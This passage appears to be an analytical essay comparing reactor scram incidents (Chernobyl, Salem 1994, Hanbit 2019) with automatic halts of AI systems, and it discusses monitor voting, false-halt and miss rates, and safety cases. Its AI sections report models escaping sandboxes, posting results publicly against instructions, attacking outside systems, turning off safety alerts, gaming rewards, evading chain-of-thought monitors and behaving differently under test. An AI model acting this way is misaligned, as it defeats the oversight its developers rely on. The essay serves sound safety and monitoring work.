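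The operators skipped one shutdown that the rules required. RBMK operators tracked the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the absorption still in the core, measured in control rods. If it fell to 15, they had to shut the reactor down immediately. On the morning of April 25, they ran the reactor below that limit for more than six hours. The computer's figure was unreliable because it left out 12 rods, but the commission still considered the operation a violation, and probably a deliberate one. It also concluded that the violation did not cause the accident or affect its consequences.

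The margin was too low again by about 01:00 the next day. The computer that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. The procedures also described the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread, so the operators had little reason to think a low margin could make a scram dangerous.

The commission found that designers who had to choose between shutting a unit down and keeping it running for economic reasons used to keep it running. The steam-drum trip, for example, needed a different setpoint at low power, and equipment could have switched it automatically. The designers left the operators to change it instead, because the water level can fall during an emergency reduction in reactor power, and the higher setpoint would then shut the reactor down completely.

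That is the clearest finding of scram avoidance in any of these cases, but the trip it concerned did not affect the accident. The commission made no similar finding about why the operators withdrew the rods. They were trying to raise power after it fell to 30 megawatts at 00:28, and they settled for 200 although the test called for at least 700.

A scram a minute earlier would have taken place under almost the same conditions. Shutting the reactor down when the power first collapsed, before the operators had withdrawn so many rods, would probably have been safer, but no one had calculated the power distribution in the core from that point on. The commission also described how the same danger could arise without operator error. After an automatic power reduction from full power, the margin could fall below 15 in about an hour, and a scram could then have caused a similar accident.

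The Soviet authorities later told the IAEA that they had made the scram faster, displayed the margin in the control room, required two keys to bypass emergency protection and forbidden that bypass while the reactor was at power.

### Salem Unit 1, April 1994

On April 7, 1994, eleven years after the breaker failures, operators at Salem Unit 1 tried to keep the reactor running while the plant was losing its condenser. Marsh grass from the river was clogging the screens on the plant's cooling water intake. The reactor was already down to about 73 percent power. As the circulating pumps shut down, the operators cut power by 1 percent and then by as much as 8 percent a minute. Soon only one of the six pumps was running, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 94-90* (1994).

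The automatic rod control had been out of service for about a month, so the operators moved the rods by hand and added boron, which takes time to work. They mistakenly thought the reactor was stable, and the shift supervisor sent the operator at the reactor controls to switch electrical loads. The boron was still lowering the power, and the reactor's water cooled below the minimum temperature allowed for a running reactor.

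The supervisor began withdrawing rods himself, then told the relatively inexperienced operator to raise the power without saying how far or how fast. Power rose from 7 to 25 percent, where a low-power trip scrammed the reactor. The protection system had automatically restored that trip when power fell below 10 percent.

The scram closed the turbine valves, which sent a pressure wave through the steam lines. The instruments read this as high steam flow for about 30 milliseconds. High steam flow together with cold water is a sign of a broken steam pipe, so one of the two safety systems began injecting water into the reactor. The signal was too short to trigger the other, and the operators needed time to work out which valves had moved.

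Meanwhile, the injected water filled the pressurizer, the tank whose steam normally cushions pressure changes. A steam generator safety valve then opened, the reactor's water cooled and lost pressure quickly, and a second injection started.

The pressurizer relief valves opened more than 300 times during the event. They wore badly and needed repair, but they kept the pressure within limits, and the fuel and containment were undamaged. If each opening had the 2 percent chance of sticking that the NRC used for Babcock & Wilcox plants, the chance of none sticking in 300 openings would have been about 1 in 400. Either these valves were more reliable, or repeated openings of the same valve are not independent trials.

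The reactor's protection system was working throughout. Inspectors criticized only one bypass, in which a senior supervisor defeated a condenser vacuum interlock to try to restart a circulating pump. He left the control room to do it, and only three operators remained there when the reactor's power became abnormal.

The evidence on motive is ambiguous. *Salem 1 Augmented Inspection Team (AIT) Findings* (Martin, 1994) reported that managers had given operators no explicit guidance on when to trip the turbine or reactor, so the operators tried to use the normal procedures. Managers had also set up special crews to clear the grass when the tides brought it in, which usually restored the pumps without a turbine or reactor trip. That arrangement was reasonable, but it may have led operators to think they were expected to keep the plant running.

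Martin also noted that the plant owner's investigation had named operator error as the root cause without trying to find out why the errors occurred. The NRC was most concerned that managers had failed to give operators the guidance, equipment and staffing they needed to deal with the grass they faced every day. Neither investigation established that the operators were avoiding a scram.

An earlier scram would probably have led to a milder event. The first injection needed both the false steam-flow signal, which had appeared after turbine stops since at least 1989, and cold reactor water, which came from mistakes during the power reduction. If the operators had scrammed while the temperature was still near normal, the pressure wave would probably not have started an injection. They would still have had to manage a plant with little or no condenser cooling and faulty controls on the steam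 relief valves.

The incident also shows the limits of replacing scrams with power cuts. The cut at Salem was only about a third as fast as the automatic runbacks that the Babcock & Wilcox owners wanted, but operators were coordinating the reactor and turbine by hand, at a rate that even the automatic rod control could not have followed without added boron. Before Salem restarted, the NRC required repairs to the valves and protection system, better training, and guidance on loss of condenser vacuum and on tripping the turbine.

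### Hanbit Unit 1, May 2019

On May 10, 2019, staff at Hanbit Unit 1 in South Korea were testing the control rods after a maintenance shutdown when power rose to about 18 percent. The limit for the test was 5 percent, and exceeding it required an immediate shutdown. Operators put rods back in and power fell within minutes, but they did not shut the reactor down until nearly 12 hours later. The country's nuclear regulator also found that someone without a reactor operator's license had moved the rods.

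The plant's automatic protection was available. Its owner, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, said the reactor would have scrammed automatically at 25 percent power. The reported findings concerned calculation errors, inexperience and poor supervision, with no clear evidence that staff were trying to protect a scram record. Because power had already fallen, a prompt shutdown would have changed little physically that day. But it would have stopped a crew that had just lost control of the power from operating a critical reactor before anyone understood what had happened.

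### What so few cases can show

| Incident | Was a trip disabled, delayed or broken? | Did investigators find scram avoidance? | Would an earlier scram have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 3, 1980 | Broken | No | Probably not |
| Salem 1, 1983 | Broken | No | No |
| Chernobyl 4, 1986 | Several disabled, mostly within the rules | Among the designers, but for a trip that did not affect the accident | Not in the last minutes |
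| Salem 1, 1994 | No, but operators did not scram by hand | No, and the motive remains unclear | Probably |
| Hanbit 1, 2019 | Manual shutdown delayed | Not in the reported findings | Probably not |

Investigators did not trace any of these incidents to a program for reducing scrams. The 1994 Salem incident is the only American case that came after most of the fall in scrams, and the one where an earlier scram would most clearly have helped. Browns Ferry and the Salem breaker failures came before the industry's 1985 commitment, so they can't show how that commitment affected safety. They are better evidence about neglected maintenance and failures with a shared cause.

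Five incidents are too few to estimate how often operators delay a scram, and they are not a random sample. Each became known because something visibly went wrong. The first Salem failure would have gone unnoticed for longer, perhaps permanently, if the breakers had not failed again three days later. Failures found in tests usually get less attention than failed scrams.

Late scrams by operators are even harder to find. After a scram, NRC inspectors may notice that operators waited too long. But if operators wait past the point where a procedure requires a scram and the plant recovers, there is no scram to follow up. Leaving out these cases hides behavior that could become a habit, because waiting would seem to have worked.

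The sample is also biased in the other direction. Operators may often wait a few seconds, identify a false alarm and correctly avoid a scram. Nobody investigates those cases either, so we can't tell from the incidents how often waiting was the right choice.

Investigators can also get the motive wrong, or fail to look for it. People rarely volunteer that they were protecting a performance score, and the Salem owner's review in 1994 looked no further than operator error. The first official account can also depend heavily on who supplies it, as it did after Chernobyl. For six years, the IAEA publicly blamed the operators for blocking a trip that it said would have saved the reactor. It changed its view only after learning that the scram itself was dangerous.

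## What carries over to automatic halts of AI systems

An automatic halt happens when a monitor stops an AI system without waiting for a person to decide. The monitor may stop a user session, a training run or an agent, which is an AI system that takes many actions of its own to complete a task. A false halt, the counterpart of a spurious trip, is a stop that no actual problem warranted. In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic described several kinds of stop, only some of them automatic.

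| What happens | Who decides | Nearest reactor counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person | Software | Automatic scram |
| A monitor pauses a session, and the user can resume it | Software, then the user | Automatic scram with a quick restart |
| Staff receive an alert and pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was false | People, with stopping as the default | Manual scram that a procedure requires |
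| A company suspends training or withholds a model | Managers | Planned shutdown |

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the staff who receive the alert are expected to do the pausing, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Nolan's (2026) press report, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, instead described the rule as an automatic pause.

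The company pauses, which drew the most attention, can't show how well any monitor works, because managers ordered them after the fact. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for two weeks on its newest models, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both were reacting partly to incidents in which their models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. The blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had deceived users and exceeded its permissions in tests. That decision can't show how well a monitor works either.

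### What developers have published

The most detailed account of a halt is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had given some staff limited use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

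OpenAI withdrew access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI then reran a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

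This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the safeguards were tested on the same incidents that shaped them, so the result may not hold for new kinds of misbehavior. The severity ratings are also questionable. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out. A nuclear regulator would want to know what such a command could have done as well as what it did.

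OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards." Plant owners made the same claim when they asked to raise a setpoint, but they had to file the analysis behind it. OpenAI's account includes no rates of false halts or missed actions from before or after the tuning, so outsiders can't check its claim.

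*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that watches security tests for escape attempts and can end a task before the suspect action runs, but the paper gives no false-halt rate for it either. It reports that, during a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its production training environments for defects such as broken tasks. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training. If reviewers make that mistake often, a false-alarm rate based on their verdicts will be too high.

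The closest figure to an alarm rate comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. The trade site SecurityBrief reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of runs, a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately provoking misbehavior, so the false alarm rate must be lower. But this system only reviewed conversations after the fact, and a developer might choose different settings for a monitor that can stop work.

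OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the four layers of monitoring to which the company had expanded by October. Simple detectors read the model's internal activity, a reviewing model reads its recent reasoning and actions, an investigating agent reconstructs the case, and a further automated investigation can compare the transcript with network records. When OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the company ran this reconstruction itself and that no one has published an independent validation.

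A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The alert led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on its most advanced models.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable. A safety case for an automatic halt would need to include how often the halt fails and how often it stops good work, the two numbers missing from the July and August accounts.

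### What a false halt costs

A needless scram puts a reactor at some risk because cooling can fail afterward, while a false halt of an AI session usually wastes only time and computing. Developers can therefore tolerate far more false halts than plant owners can tolerate needless scrams, and they have less reason to give up even a little protection to avoid them.

Halting some agents can itself cause harm. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, the records may be in worse shape than if the agent had finished or never started. For agents like this, a halt is an initiating event, much as a scram is, so the developer needs a procedure for stopping them safely as well as a way to trigger the halt.

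False halts also do indirect harm because people come to expect them. The Salem operators in 1983 lost time partly because false indications had made them distrust their alarms. In its account, Anthropic doesn't link its reviewers' mistaken dismissals to earlier false alarms, but it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working to make the flags more precise.

Stopping the system may not end the harm either, just as a reactor keeps producing decay heat after a scram. OpenAI quickly closed the model's unauthorized GitHub submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. After a real halt, a developer may have to cancel passwords, recall published material and check for other agents at work.

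### Removing the causes of halts

This method carries over best because it reduces real demands as well as false ones. Much of what sets off an AI monitor is a defect in the agent's surroundings that better preparation would have prevented, like a faulty feedwater controller in a nuclear plant. Anthropic found that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the target is offline or the task can't be done. In one incident at Anthropic, the fictional target of a security exercise had the same name as a real website, and the models had been told they had no internet access when they did.

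The fixes are ordinary quality control. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable, verify that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation, and state the limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, but the statement "you do not have internet access" becomes false.

An Anthropic experiment also supports this approach. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating. In simulated security tests, it then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several publicly available models, did not misbehave as much. The comparison with the earlier version is a good control, but training on 80 defective environments is far more extreme than a normal training mix in which roughly one in ten environments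 had a problem.

OpenAI found a different cause in its long-running model, which retained instructions less well as sessions grew longer. Training it to retain them kept it within its limits for longer. Like a more reliable pump, this training reduces how often the monitor has to act and leaves the monitor unchanged.

Fixing the cause of a scram cannot teach a reactor to avoid detection. But training an AI model directly to set off fewer alarms may improve its behavior or may only teach it to look better. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

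### Voting among independent monitors

Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs a day, and each monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of ordinary runs and misses 5 percent of bad ones. The arithmetic is simpler than for reactor channels because each run is a separate decision, with no test interval or repair time.

If each monitor independently raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of good runs and misses 5 percent of bad ones, requiring two monitors to agree cuts the chance of a false halt to 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. But a bad run gets through if either monitor misses it, which happens 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, of the time. If two out of three monitors must agree, any of three pairs can cause a false halt, so the chance is about 3 in a million. A bad run then gets through only if at least two monitors miss it, which happens 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725 percent, of the time.

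| Arrangement | False halts | Bad runs missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10 a day | 50 |
| Two that must agree, independent errors | 1 in 100 days | 98 |
| Two out of three, independent errors | 1 in 33 days | 7 |
| Two that must agree, every error shared | 10 a day | 50 |
| Two out of three, every error shared | 10 a day | 50 |
| Two out of three, a tenth of errors shared | 1 a day | 11 |

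Monitors that share every error always give the same answer, so the extra ones only add cost. Sharing even a tenth of their errors makes false halts more than 30 times as common as with independent monitors, though still a tenth as common as with a single monitor.

The value of voting also depends on how rare bad runs are. If one run a day is bad, a single monitor produces ten false halts for each real one, so only about 9 percent of its halts are justified. If a halt requires two of three monitors to agree and their errors are independent, 97 percent are justified. If the monitors share a tenth of their errors, about half are. A reviewer would reasonably treat alarms very differently in these three cases.

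A developer can measure how many errors two monitors share by running them side by side on ordinary work. Both should raise a false alarm on the same run about once in 100 days if their errors are independent, and about once a day if they share a tenth of their errors. Shared misses take longer to measure because the developer needs runs known to be bad. Out of 1,000 such runs, two independent monitors would both miss two or three, compared with 50 if they shared every error.

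AI monitors can make the same errors if they share an underlying model, training data or evidence. Many read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Research reported by Fortune (2026), some of it by Anthropic, shows that this text doesn't always reflect the model's real motivations. A misleading passage could fool every monitor that relies on it. A better set of monitors would draw on different kinds of evidence, such as the model's internal activity, its actions and network traffic.

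OpenAI's layers use different evidence, but they run in sequence instead of voting. For most traffic, a case reaches the next layer only if the one before flags it, which resembles a rule that every monitor must agree. If three layers each independently missed 5 percent of bad runs, together they would miss about 14 percent. OpenAI therefore has good reason to tune the first layer to catch as much as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes this approach. OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding traffic skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewing model.

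Computing requirements help explain the choice of a sequence over parallel systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors, so three complete systems running in parallel and voting would take about 60 percent.

### Milder steps before a full stop

The AI equivalent of a runback would reduce what an agent can do while it keeps working, for example by cutting its network connection or letting it read files but not change them. Handing the task to a weaker model comes closest to a runback because it directly lowers the system's capability. It would help less if the weaker model kept the same permissions and followed the same bad plan.

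Blocking one action and letting the agent continue is a poor substitute for a full halt. When a scanner blocked one of its attempts, OpenAI's long-running model found a way around the scanner. A system that blocks actions therefore also needs a full halt, perhaps triggered by a second attempt at the same goal.

Developers can also often freeze a run and resume it where it stopped, a mild step that reactors lack. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaces a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Unless they act sooner, a bad run could continue for about an hour. Freezing the run as soon as the alert goes out would remove the second half hour. If ten false alarms a day each froze a run for 30 minutes, the developer would lose five hours of run time spread over 10,000 runs. Freezing a large training run costs much more, so the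 same rule might not suit it.

Developers can also keep some training work going after a problem without returning everything to normal at once, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. In February, Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the behavior appeared, and fixed the environments responsible. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped many of its research runs, then restored a more limited and secure way to run code before clearing each kind of work individually.

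### Scheduled tests of the halt

AI developers can test a halt far more thoroughly than plant owners can test a scram. A developer can feed a recorded bad run through a copy of the whole system and see whether it stops, rather than testing the protection in pieces. If a monitor catches all of about 60 known bad runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs, all caught, which is practical for software but not for scrams at one plant.

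These numbers apply only to bad runs like the ones in the test. Sixty variations on one incident are closer to one test than to sixty, and OpenAI's replay of the July attack is one incident no matter how many alerts it produced.

The test also has to follow the path a real halt would take. Salem's weekly breaker exercise did not, and an AI developer could make the same mistake by checking that a monitor raises an alert but not that the run then stops.

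Much of the published testing is of containment, the barrier around the system. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox before an evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continually trying to reach the internet or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. These exercises can expose a weak barrier, but developers must also test whether the monitor would have stopped the attempt.

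The reactor formula for the best test interval doesn't carry over, because it assumes that parts fail at a steady rate between tests, and software doesn't wear out. An automatic halt is more likely to break when someone changes the model, the monitor or the tools that an agent can use, so each of those changes should trigger a test, even if no scheduled test is due.

### Bypasses that someone has to renew

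The July incidents happened while safeguards were reduced or off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's monitors for misbehavior were not active in the evaluations where the incident began. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so that testers could measure their full abilities. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and that configuration was wrong.

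Switching off an AI system's safeguards for a test is as legitimate as bypassing a reactor channel for a test, but nuclear rules limit how long a bypass can last. Under Georgia Power's six-hour rule, forgetting about a failed channel pushed the plant toward a scram. An AI developer could copy this by giving every exemption a named owner, a log entry and an expiry time, and stopping the run if the exemption lapses. Before the exemption starts, the developer should also confirm that the sandbox and the remaining monitors work.

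Anthropic is building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. AI systems need an additional rule, since an agent with enough access may create a bypass itself. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). An AI system therefore must not be able to change its monitor or give itself permission to do so.

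### Counting missed halts beside false ones

A developer that reports only its false halts can lower that figure by making its monitor less sensitive, as a plant could with its scram count. Publishing missed halts as well would reveal this. Blocked actions belong in the count too, since otherwise a developer could replace halts with blocks, just as a plant can avoid recording a scram by using a runback.

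Missed halts are harder to count because nobody has flagged them. OpenAI has one good method, which is to have the reviewing model check a random 5 percent of the activity that the first layer didn't flag. Each bad run found in the sample suggests about 20 in all the unflagged activity.

The method works only at large scale. If one run in 10,000 is bad and the first layer misses 5 percent of those, 10 million runs would include 50 missed bad runs, and the sample would catch two or three. At 10,000 runs a day, the sample would catch about one every 400 days. A smaller developer would do better to review a larger share of the riskiest work, such as runs with internet access. At any scale, sampling can't reveal kinds of misbehavior that the reviewing model can't detect.

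Employee reports give a separate check. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. Thirty reports, all flagged, would rule out only miss rates above about 10 percent, and employees probably notice the more obvious cases.

### Leaving manual halts out of the score

No study measured whether counting manual scrams made operators hesitate, so the case for protecting manual halts rests more on caution than on evidence. Protecting them takes little effort, because a developer can record every halt that a person starts and still keep the number out of that person's or team's performance review.

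OpenAI's 30-minute rule already rightly favors pausing, because staff have to show that an alarm is false to keep running. The NRC's instruction to the Salem operators after the 1983 failures also favored shutting down. But staff under pressure to finish a training run could still dismiss alarms too quickly. The log should therefore include the time from alert to pause and the reason for each dismissal, and someone outside the team should recheck a sample of the dismissals.

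In an AI system, the model itself can also start a manual halt. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier, while its long-running model often kept trying. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations select for persistence. If training rewards only finished tasks, stopping to report a problem earns the same score as failing. Giving credit for a justified stop would remove that penalty, although a model might then learn to stop whenever a task is hard.

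### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor trip system compares a measurement with a limit that comes from physics. Pressure either has or hasn't reached 2,385 psig, and engineers can calculate what happens beyond that limit. An AI monitor has to judge whether a series of actions was authorized, and competent reviewers can disagree about that, so the rate of false halts depends partly on who labels them. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior can emerge at each level of capability.

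The nuclear estimates also drew on long records of equipment that changed slowly, such as the Idaho analysts' 12 years of reports on one family of reactors. AI models change faster. In late September, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and a GPT-6.2 version followed. A miss rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor, so evidence doesn't build up from year to year as it did for trip breakers.

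Nuclear plants must report scrams to a regulator within hours, under a common definition. AI companies mostly write their own accounts of halts, and each chooses what to count. OpenAI and Anthropic have both arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review their incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable, whereas the company pauses had been ad hoc. The same standard could apply to halt statistics.

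AI models, unlike reactors, also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the reverse of what researchers had expected. Models that scored better in testing still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could rank models even though they gave the wrong rates. Replaying recorded runs avoids part of this problem, because recorded behavior can't change in response to a test, but it covers only what earlier models did.

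Newer models may also be harder to monitor. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A monitor can therefore become less effective when the model changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Fewer scrams at a reactor means fewer faults, less sensitive protection or luck, but fewer halts of an AI system could also mean that the model has learned what the monitor overlooks. One way to check is to keep a separate monitor entirely out of training and see whether its alarms fall as fast as those of the monitor used in training.
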